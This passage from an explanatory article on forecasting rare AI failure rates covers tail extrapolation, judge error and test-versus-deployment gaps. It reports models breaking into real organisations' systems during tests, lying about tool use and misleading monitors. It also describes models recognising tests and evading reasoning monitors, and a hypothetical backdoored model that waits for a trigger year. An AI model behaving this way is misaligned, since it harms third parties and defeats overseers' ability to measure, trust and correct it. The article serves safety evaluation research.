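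The 41 also leave out another pair of models, because ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the batch fails, and 698 of this pair's 1,024 answers failed. The slope estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high, while reweighting came within 6% of the reference counts. Reichherzer and colleagues added the limit after drawing this pair's reference counts, so the figure of 37 out of 41 excludes two large misses that the earlier rules would have included.

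### Why should the line be straight?

When the agent chooses between two words, the straight line follows from the math. Suppose the agent writes either "order" or "ask", and only "order" leads to a violation. The odds of "order" are 1 to 1 in the less safe model and 1 to 10,000 in the safer one. Averaging the scores makes the odds 1 to 100 at a blend of 0.5 and 1 to 1,000 at 0.75, so the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line. When failures are rare, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so the logarithm of the probability falls in a nearly straight line too.

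Whole answers carry no such guarantee. Reichherzer and colleagues call the straight stretch "an empirical property", and the developers of logit-path extrapolation likewise warn that it may break in other settings. The formula for the bend shows what a straight line would require:

bend = (variance of G among the failures) − (average over the failures of the variance of d, summed over their words)

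The two terms nearly cancel if failure depends on one word and the rest of the answer varies independently of it. Short pieces of code with a single form of failure come close to this, which may be why the estimates did well there. If some kinds of failure fade much faster than others, as in the insult example, the variance of G is large and the curve bends upwards, so a straight-line forecast is too low. Near a failure rate of 100%, the curve bends the other way because the rate cannot rise any further. A slope measured there is too shallow, so the forecast is too high.

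The error from an uncorrected bend grows with the square of the distance, so forecasting twice as far makes the error about four times as large. Auditors can estimate the bend where they take the batch, but they learn little from this about the bend further along.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied steering, a related way of changing a model gradually. It pushes the model's internal state towards a concept, such as joy, with adjustable strength. In their theory, the total probability of words linked to the concept follows an S-shaped curve as the strength increases, and experiments on real models mostly matched this. The bottom of a standard S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, which fits the results of the blending experiments. But the theory allows the S to be stretched unevenly, so the bottom may not be straight.

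They also found that the probability of most individual words rises to a peak and then falls as the strength increases. If blends behave the same way, a failure defined as one exact phrase could be more common partway along the path than at the less safe end. A line fitted between the peak and the less safe end would then slope the wrong way. Auditors would do better to count every answer with the harmful effect, whatever its wording.

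### Events with known probabilities

Checking a forecast of one in a billion by counting would take many billions of runs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) therefore mostly used events whose probabilities they could work out without counting, typically that a particular word appears somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 words or word fragments. At each step the model's output gives the probability of each word coming next, so every run adds to the estimate for every word in the vocabulary, including words that never appear. They tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

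The method is a form of importance sampling with a separate failure-prone model for each event, so it does not assume a straight line. For events on GPT-2 Small rarer than one in 10 million, once that model was ready, 128 samples were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. For events between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method used less than 1/800 as much computing as plain counting, including the computing needed to prepare the failure-prone model.

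The advantage shrinks for more complicated events. For the event that three given words all appear, in any order, the method was 11 times as efficient as plain counting in the rarest case, which had a probability of about four in a million. In the most common case, with a probability of about seven in 1,000, plain counting was about 150 times as efficient as the method. On single words, the larger model, Gemma-2, needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 Small for the same accuracy.

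Yang and colleagues also warn that the weights in a batch are not proof that the failure-prone model covers every way the event can happen. They could detect a gap here by comparing their estimates with known probabilities, but the auditors of a purchasing agent that splits its orders have no such probabilities.

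## What makes tail forecasts go wrong, and can it be seen in advance?

Before launch, the purchasing agent's auditors have no violations to compare a forecast with, but they can still work out which parts of the method produce errors and whether each part raises or lowers the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum did this for the Gumbel-tail method, which extends a straight line through the ten highest scores in a test.

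### Four sources of error

Let q(y) be the score that one task in e^y exceeds, so that a larger y means a rarer task. The method assumes that q rises in a straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum take the forecast, Q̂, subtract the highest score that the deployment actually produces, Y, and split the difference into parts:

Q̂ − Y = T + C − G + remainder

A positive difference means the forecast was too high, and a negative one means the deployment was riskier than forecast. Each part is measured in units of the tail's slope, which is how much the score rises when tasks become about 2.7 times rarer. An error of +1 has the same effect as drawing the line correctly but reading it for a deployment about 2.7 times too large.

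The rank term, T, is noise from relying on so few scores. The method treats the highest of m test scores as the one-in-(m + 1) score, but about 63% of the time that score is really rarer. This makes scores seem to rise faster with rarity than they really do, so the forecast is usually too high. On a perfectly straight tail, the average error is +0.8 for a deployment ten times the size of the test and +2.3 for one a thousand times the size. With an error of +2.3, extrapolating from 10,000 tasks to 10 million gives, on average, the right answer for about 95 million tasks.

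Assigning slightly different rarities to the ten scores could remove this average error, but individual forecasts would still scatter widely. With 44 test scores and 891 deployment tasks, the typical error on a straight tail is about 3.2 slopes. Schwarzer and Niekum show that even the best rule for using the same ten scores could cut the mean squared error by only about half.

The curvature term C is proportional to −q″(y), which measures how the tail bends. The straight-line forecast overshoots if scores level off as tasks get rarer and undershoots if they climb faster and faster.

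The remainder is negligible for tails close to exponential. For a power law or a tail with a maximum value, it stays about as large as the rank term however big the test is. When Schwarzer and Niekum extended 5,000 simulated scores to 50,000, the remainder was about −0.7 for a power law and +5.7 for scores spread evenly up to a maximum.

A missing failure mode is a kind of failure too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. G is how far the worst score of that kind exceeds the worst of all other scores. G is never negative and the formula subtracts it, so it can only make the forecast too low, which is the dangerous direction. Heavy tails also make the forecast too low, but unlike a missing failure mode, they leave some evidence in the test scores.

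### A flaw in one task out of 50,000

Suppose that one request in 50,000 comes with a quotation that states prices in thousands of dollars. The agent reads $12,000 as $12 and overspends on nine out of ten of these requests. The chance that an audit of 10,000 tasks contains no such quotation is

(1 − 1/50,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.2) ≈ 82%

In a year of 10 million tasks, the company can expect 200 such tasks and 180 violations. The earlier forecast, based on this agent's ordinary tasks, was that the year's riskiest task would fail about 11% of the time, but the true rate is 90%.

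No forecasting rule fitted to the other tasks can detect the flaw, because an otherwise identical agent without it would get the same audit scores and therefore the same forecast. A generalized Pareto fit can correct for a heavy tail, and fitting 50 scores instead of ten can reduce noise, but neither adds information about the quotations. Correcting the forecast by its average error on earlier models removes only errors that recur from one model to the next.

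A larger audit helps, but the forecast doesn't improve steadily with size. With 50,000 tasks, the auditors would have a 37% chance of seeing no such quotation, a 37% chance of seeing one and a 26% chance of seeing more. One or two extreme scores among the ten highest can shift the line a lot, so the forecast would depend mostly on luck. With a million tasks, there would be about 20 such quotations. All ten of the highest scores would come from them, so the forecast would describe the flaw itself.

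The auditors also cannot rule out a missing mode by showing that their test tasks resemble real ones overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of tasks can be almost identical by standard measures of difference while their highest scores differ by any amount. In their construction, only about two tasks in the whole deployment come from the dangerous group.

If the auditors know roughly how the mix will change, they can allow for it. For example, if they are confident that no level of risk is more than five times as common in real use as in the audit, they can forecast for 50 million tasks instead of 10 million. In the running example, this raises the figure for the riskiest task from 11% to about 17%. The adjustment fails for any kind of request that the audit left out, because multiplying a frequency of zero still gives zero.

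### Errors of both signs on real conversations

Schwarzer and Niekum measured the forecast's error on WildChat messages and replies, using five scores and always forecasting for a deployment ten times the size of the test. The table gives the average error in slopes. "Surprise" is how improbable a reply is under a small language model.

| Score | 1,000 test prompts | 5,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
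| Length of the reply | +0.58 | +1.85 | +0.99 |
| Toxicity, rated by a classifier | +1.09 | +2.46 | +0.95 |
| Chance that the reply begins with an offensive word | −2.53 | +0.35 | +3.38 |
| Average surprise per word | +1.71 | +0.83 | +0.60 |
| Total surprise | +1.32 | −0.66 | −2.14 |

If the tails were straight, every figure would be close to +0.79, the average of the rank term. Only the figure for average surprise per word approaches that value as the test grows. For the offensive words, the forecast is too low with a small test and too high with a large one, so a developer who found the method cautious at one test size could not assume it would be cautious at another.

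Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that three of the tails (length, toxicity and offensive words) are bounded. The scores would then level off somewhere between the rarest test prompt and the rarest deployment prompt, while the fitted line keeps rising. The ten highest test scores would not show the bend because it lies beyond the range of the test. The errors resemble those for simulated scores with a fixed maximum, which supports this explanation, but the figures vary too much between test sizes to confirm it.

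Small tests produced the worst underestimates. With 44 toxic prompts in the test, the real maximum for the eleven models mentioned earlier was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast at each model's worst deployment size. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model instead of the forecast. They randomly split a large set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then extrapolate a line from the test scores. They adjust the model to reduce the distance between that line and the highest deployment scores, and repeat with new splits.

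A model can become easier to forecast by becoming more likely to fail. Training without a safeguard and with a fixed split reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but raised the highest probability of a failure from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the training therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a task's risk.

They tested it in two small experiments, each with a rare kind of task that the test usually missed. In the password game, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters has to keep a password secret. Machine-optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none and a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. In the grid world, an agent has to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks.

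| Method | Password game | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast afterwards | under 6 | 6 |
| Training directly for lower risk | under 6 | 15 |
| Training for an accurate forecast | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for an accurate forecast, then correcting it | about 75 | 52 |

A factor of 60 in squared error is a factor of about eight in the error itself. In the password game, both kinds of training also lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. The score covered only the first word of a reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of several larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained models never did.

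Real conversations were harder. In the first attempt, on toxic WildChat prompts, the models mostly produced asterisks instead of usable replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that they trained no model above 8 billion parameters, that their main tasks are artificial, and that the new tasks were always of kinds covered in training. The training also requires scores for a deployment-sized set of tasks. The purchasing agent's developer could use this training to make known rare problems easier to forecast, but could include the misread quotations only if it already knew about them.

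### Failures that arrive together

The formula treats each task as an independent draw, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses, whereas human buyers each have their own. If a large supplier changes the layout of its quotations, every copy of a purchasing agent may misread them at the same time.

This doesn't have to change the average number of violations, but it makes the number vary more from year to year. Suppose the company expects 40 violations a year. If they are independent, 95% of years will have between about 28 and 53. If they come in batches of 20, there are two batches a year on average, but 14% of years have none and 5% have at least 100 violations. A year without violations is then much weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

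Repeated requests also affect the forecast for the riskiest task. Suppose the 10 million tasks are 100,000 different requests, each made 100 times. The forecast failure rate for the riskiest request is then 2%, rather than the 11% forecast for the riskiest of 10 million different tasks. But a request with a 2% chance of failing each time has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

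### Users who adapt

A forecast made from past requests also assumes that people will keep asking for the same things. Williams and colleagues warn that "usage distributions are not fixed" and that recent conversations may not represent how people will use a more capable model.

The model's own behaviour causes part of the change. Suppose the agent refers 40,000 requests a year to a manager, and staff in a hurry reword one in ten until the order goes through. If rewording raises the chance of a violation from one in 10,000 to one in 100, those 4,000 requests will produce an average of 40 violations instead of 0.4. A shift of that size is plausible, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. An audit based on requests from before the agent's launch would contain none of these rewordings, because staff had no referrals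 to work around.

### Judges that err more often than the agent

A language model that judges the runs makes errors of its own. If it catches a share r of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless runs, then

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this formula to measure how often its users see prohibited content. If 0.1% of the content is prohibited and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flags are false.

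False flags inflate the measured failure rate more as failures get rarer. Suppose the purchasing agent breaks the rules in one run out of 100,000, and the judge catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. In a million runs, the judge would flag about nine real violations and 1,000 harmless runs, so the measured rate would be about 100 times too high.

The standard correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the formula for the true rate:

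true rate = (measured rate − f)/(r − f)

The correction is almost useless here. The auditors would have to know f with an uncertainty much smaller than one in 100,000. To get the standard error down to even half of that, they would need to run the judge on about 40 million runs already known to be harmless. Having people check the 1,009 flagged runs and find the nine real violations would take far less work. The correction also becomes unstable when r is close to f, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

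False flags can make a tail forecast too low, even though they raise every measured probability. In the running example, the elicitation probability was 0.0001 at the one-in-100 level and 0.001 at the one-in-1,000 level. A judge that wrongly flags one run in 1,000 would raise these measurements to 0.0011 and 0.002. The tail would then seem to rise much more slowly, so the forecast for the year's riskiest task would drop from 11% to about 1.4%.

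A judge can also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that reviewed AI agents handling real transactions and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing, and no formula can turn zero flags into an estimate of the true rate. Correcting for a judge that misses this much would raise the purchasing agent's upper limit fivefold, to 15,000 violations a year. Only people checking a sample of unflagged runs could discover how much the judge misses.

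### Checks an auditor can run

The easiest check is to plot the highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity. A steady bend suggests that a straight-line extrapolation will be inaccurate, and a sudden jump suggests that the top scores come from a different kind of task.

Changing the number of fitted scores gives a numerical test of whether the tail is straight. When Schwarzer and Niekum varied it from 10 to 500, the error for reply length followed the curve they had calculated for a straight tail, with the forecast going from too high to too low at around 80 scores. The error for average surprise per word instead climbed from +1.1 to +6.7. Auditors can run this test without knowing the error, by checking whether the forecast drifts further than it would for a straight tail.

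They can also fit the line to 1,000 of the audit's tasks, compare the forecast with the highest score among the other 9,000, and repeat this with many random splits. The splits are not independent tests, though, because the highest score in the audit falls in the held-out part 90% of the time. The check also extends the line by only a factor of nine, while the real forecast must extend it by a factor of 1,000.

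Sorting the tasks by kind shows which ones determine the forecast. Suppose all ten of the highest scores come from orders to foreign suppliers, which make up 2% of the audit. The forecast then depends on only 200 of the 10,000 tasks. The auditors can test many more foreign orders, fit a tail model to that group separately, and weight the result by the group's share of real use.

None of these checks detects a kind of task that the audit never included, but the auditors can estimate how common such tasks are. The Good–Turing estimate, published by I. J. Good in 1953, is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once divided by the sample size. If 30 kinds of request appeared once among the 10,000 tasks, about 0.3% of real requests, or 30,000 a year, belong to kinds that the auditors have not seen. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous those requests are, and it depends on how the auditors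 define a kind. If they sort requests only by country and currency, a quotation in thousands of dollars doesn't count as a separate kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to include kinds that appeared too few times to test properly.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same estimate to defects that users report in beta tests. The paper calls the estimate a conservative upper bound, but the bound holds only on average. In one of its simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true probability only 53% of the time. If an audit finds no failures, the estimate for failures is zero, which adds nothing to the audit result. The auditors therefore learn more by applying the estimate to kinds of request.

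The estimate is also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimate's error for 10,000 tasks is at most about five percentage points. That bound is far larger than the 0.3% in the example.

Auditors who check such a bound after every batch and stop when it is low enough are more likely to stop on a lucky result. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure that stays valid however often auditors check it. The researchers tested it on records of about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. Showing that the next session had less than a 10% chance of a new kind of failure took about 3,000 sessions on average. Using a cheap judge, with human checks on only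 some runs, reduced the human labels needed to about 900 but raised the sessions needed to about 8,900. The method also lets testers choose some kinds of task more often than real users do, as long as they know by how much.

Auditors should give a range with any forecast. One way is to draw new samples at random from their tasks, with repeats allowed, and refit the line each time. If the 10,000 tasks came from 200 templates, they should draw whole templates, since tasks from the same template tend to fail together. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, resamples by task for this reason. It also reports violations confirmed by a program separately from those that depend on a judge, so readers can see how much of the result depends on the judge. For audits that rely on a judge throughout, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*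 (2025) gives an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

Resampling cannot produce a task that was not in the audit, so the auditors should print the rule-of-three limit beside the range. A flaw that affects up to 3,000 requests a year could still be missing from their 10,000 tasks.

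## Do rates estimated in tests match what happens in real use?

The most direct way to check a forecast failure rate is to release the system and measure the actual rate, but AI developers have rarely published both. The most detailed comparison comes from OpenAI and covers GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. To forecast how often the model would misbehave, Williams and colleagues had it answer real conversations from the time of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and an AI judge counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the release, the same judge counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in a sample of about 700,000 real conversations.

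### How the forecasts for GPT-5.4 turned out

The table shows eight of the 20 results as rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

| Misbehaviour | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | none |
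| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times too low |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 times too high |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 times too low |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times too low |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3 times too low |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times too low |
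| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low |

OpenAI reports that its forecasts across the GPT-5 releases had a median error of a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough for many decisions. But the nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates. The largest was for calculator hacking. OpenAI forecast that it would become much rarer, but it became three times as common.

The researchers preregistered a test of whether forecasts from their simulation would beat the assumption that every behaviour stays as common as it was under the previous model. On average the forecasts did not, though they were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most need to foresee these larger changes, but nobody knows before a release which behaviours they will affect.

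The simulation did better than OpenAI's older method, which tests each new model on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of prohibited content would become more or less common in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the older method. Among the 13 larger changes, it was right 12 times and the older method seven times.

Williams and colleagues registered one set of forecasts before the release. After it, they improved their simulation and registered a second set before looking at the real counts. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against, and both corrections made their method look worse.

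To find the cause of the errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the conversations matched real use, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the large errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the live product, and they have since fixed this.

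The comparison is also a more lenient test of the forecasts than a fully independent one would be, because the same judge marked both sets of replies. Any failure it always misses would be missing from both counts. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through OpenAI's programming interface. None of the forecasts needed extrapolation, because even the rarest of the 20 behaviours occurred about twice in 100,000 replies.

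New kinds of failure were even harder to rule out. An audit of the 700,000 real conversations found none, but the researchers calculated that it could rule out only those that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. A violation at that rate would happen 286 times a year in the purchasing agent's work.

### Waymo's record

In real use, the rates of common failures can be measured sooner than those of rare ones. The self-driving taxi company Waymo could first compare its cars with human drivers on minor crashes, because those are common. Comparing injury crashes took many more miles, and there are still too few deaths for a firm comparison.

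Even 100 million miles without a death would be far less than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. To forecast deaths in Waymo crashes from its minor crashes, we would have to assume a ratio between the two, as Heinrich did, and that ratio may not be the same for a computer driver as for people.

### Three incidents in 141,006 test runs

Large reviews of test records can seem to get around the shortage of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2026 review of 141,006 test runs in which the company's model, Claude, could have reached the internet. In three incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Its task in those tests was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude had been told that there was no internet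 access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

Three events in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 21 in a million. If the events are independent, the 95% range for the expected number is 0.62 to 8.8, or 4 to 62 in a million runs. Over the purchasing agent's 10 million tasks, that would mean 44 to 620 break-ins a year. The figure would be meaningless, because it depends on what the analyst divides by.

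| What is counted | Out of | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents in the July review | 141,006 test runs | 21 |
| 6 runs involved in those incidents | 141,006 test runs | 43 |
| 4 incidents found by September | 481 million transcripts | 0.008 |
| Runs with a severely harmful action by Claude Mythos 5, in a simulated version of one incident | 150 runs | 820,000 |

The second row differs from the first because four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same organisation, so they are much closer to one event than to four. The third row comes from a later assessment by Anthropic. The July review had missed a batch of runs that also had internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other cases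 as severe. The rate is about 2,500 times lower because nearly the same incidents are divided by a much larger number of transcripts.

The first three rows don't show how often Claude does this when it has the opportunity, which is what an outsider would want to know. All the incidents came from exercises built by one outside partner. A run in a properly sealed environment could not have produced an incident whatever the model did, so counting it only enlarges the denominator. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had working internet access, the rate among those would have been 3,000 in a million.

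The last row comes from an attempt to measure how the model behaves once it is in that situation. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution and mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic cautions that an automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, and that nobody knows how often comparable situations arise in deployment. Estimating a rate for real use would require knowing both how often the situation arises and how often the model takes such actions in it.

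Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and released models run with safeguards that these tests lacked. Both differences are good reasons to expect a rate below 21 in a million and to reject the interval, but they don't provide another interval to replace it.

A single run is also weak evidence of what a model will do next time. In one of the incidents, the model realised that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original run alone would have made it seem more restrained than it usually was.

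Failures in real use can be undercounted too. Anthropic tested whether the monitor that reviews its internal use after the fact would have caught the incidents. For the one involving Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A low failure count from such a monitor could match a low forecast even if both were wrong.

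### New requests, longer tasks and new models

A deployed system handles work that its tests did not include. Williams and colleagues measured part of this effect by making forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024, instead of recent ChatGPT conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts from the older conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

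That is a modest loss for conversations two or three years out of date. But it covers only failures common enough to count. A change in the mix of requests matters more for rare failures, because a kind of request that makes up one task in 50,000 can become several times more common without anybody noticing.

Tasks also get longer. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step, and the steps are independent, it will break a rule at least once in 0.1% of ten-step tasks and 9.5% of thousand-step tasks. Real steps are not independent, and the later ones include situations a short test never reaches. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. OpenAI's main forecasts simulated a single reply in each conversation. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several replies in early experiments, but those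 forecasts concerned chat, where a conversation seldom depends on hundreds of earlier actions.

When the developer replaces the model, the record of real use starts again. GPT-5.1's data cover the four weeks before GPT-5.2 replaced it. About 770,000 tasks without a violation, a month of the purchasing agent's work, would put an upper limit of about 39 violations a year on its rate. If the company then switched to a new model, it could keep using that limit only by assuming that the new model is no worse. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the rate of lying about tools tripled.

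Rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation comes from OpenAI adjusting the model's standing instructions after release. A forecast that is accurate for the first two weeks can therefore be wrong by the second month.

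### When the model recognises the test

All these differences would exist even if the model behaved identically whenever it received the same request. But a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. Williams and colleagues compared three signs of this in GPT-5.2, using two sets of standard tests. One set looks for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, and the other for reward hacking, where it cheats to get a good score.

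| Share of records | Real conversations | Simulated from real conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model judges the record to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model reasons about how others are checking or grading it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

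The first row shows only that the model can identify a test when asked, not that it does so unprompted and acts on it. If it does, tests can greatly underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the purchasing agent recognises 99% of the auditors' 10,000 tasks as tests and never overspends on those. The audit then has only 100 informative tasks, though the auditors believe it has 10,000. By the rule of three, the violation rate could be as high as 3%, or 300,000 violations a year. Extending a line through the highest scores would not help, because those scores would mostly reflect how the agent behaves when it knows it is being tested.

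Recent models recognise tests more often. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to the model, ran its own tests and also saw little misbehaviour. According to the newsletter Transformer, Apollo concluded that this was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested.

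OpenAI acknowledges in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Two months later, its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Test awareness is usually measured by looking for remarks about testing in that reasoning, so the improved evasion makes the measurement less reliable.

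A model that recognises it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Some of those actions might never happen on a real system. But evaluators can't simply discount them, because in the original incidents Claude did harm after wrongly concluding that real systems were part of an exercise.

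Outside reviewers have similar doubts about the case for safety as a whole. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation organisation METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which Anthropic could have stopped METR from discussing in public but did not.

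If that judgement is right, the models' clean record depends on a limit that any new model may not have. A failure rate measured on one generation would then be a poor predictor of the next generation's rate, even if the tests and users stayed the same.

### Tests built from real traffic

Replaying real conversations is the best answer to the problem of models recognising tests, because requests from real users contain little that would reveal a test (second column of the table above). When OpenAI did this, GPT-5.2 labelled the replayed conversations as tests about as often as it mislabelled real ones. The simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate on all three measures, while the standard tests for scheming and reward hacking were off by factors of between 18 and about 1,500.

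Agents are harder to test this way because their tasks depend on files, websites and messages that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a store of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. They then tested whether another model could distinguish real records from simulated ones. At first it picked the simulated record as the real one 11.6% of the time. With all the added material, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

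They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to GPT-5.4. When the same model repeated the tasks in simulation, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. Neither the model nor the tasks were new, so this checked the simulation rather than a forecast. OpenAI has since used the method on GPT-6 Astra, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 internal tasks. By the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000, or about 560 times a year for the purchasing agent.

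The purchasing agent's owner could do the same with last month's requests, which an outside auditor would not have, because only the developer or the company running the system has the real traffic. Outsiders have public collections such as WildChat, and often cannot see the model's reasoning. In the WildChat test, the average error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 3.1 without the reasoning and 2.5 with it, although a difference that small could be chance.

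### A model that waits

Real traffic cannot reveal a failure that depends on something that has not happened yet. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that silently checks, at every request, whether the year is 2032. It behaves exactly as its developers want until then, and completely differently afterwards. This is an extreme case of deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful aims pretends to be harmless until it has a chance to act on them.

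Such a model produces no near-misses. If the purchasing agent worked this way, every violation recorded in 2026 would come from ordinary confusion over invoices and limits. The auditors could fit a straight line perfectly to the tail of those violations, forecast a few dozen a year, and be right every year until 2032. They would also learn little by changing the dates on their test documents, since a capable model would probably notice other inconsistencies. Hilton compares this to cryptography, where it can be easy to check whether an input has some property but practically impossible to find one that does.

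No developer has reported a deployed model with a trigger like this, so although the example shows what the methods cannot detect, it is no evidence of how common such models are. Someone who thinks they are very unlikely can reasonably give more weight to the failures that tests reveal.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to catch deceptive models by examining their internal workings. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that even a deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for real use. The model's chance of causing a catastrophe in testing is then tiny but still higher than a harmless model's, and an estimate would only need to be good enough to tell the two apart. Auditors could randomise the details they cannot fake convincingly, such as who is president in 2032, so that a few combinations would convince the model it was in real use. They would then use the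 model's internal workings to estimate how likely those combinations are, without having to find one.

The center gives an example in which a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each active one time in 100. If they are independent, the chance is 1 in 10^40, too rare to measure by sampling. This figure applies only to the auditors' invented documents. A genuine newspaper from 2032 could activate all 20 features together, since they would share a cause, and the same model would then fail almost every time. The estimate is useful as a warning that the mechanism exists, but it would be badly misleading as a forecast for deployment.
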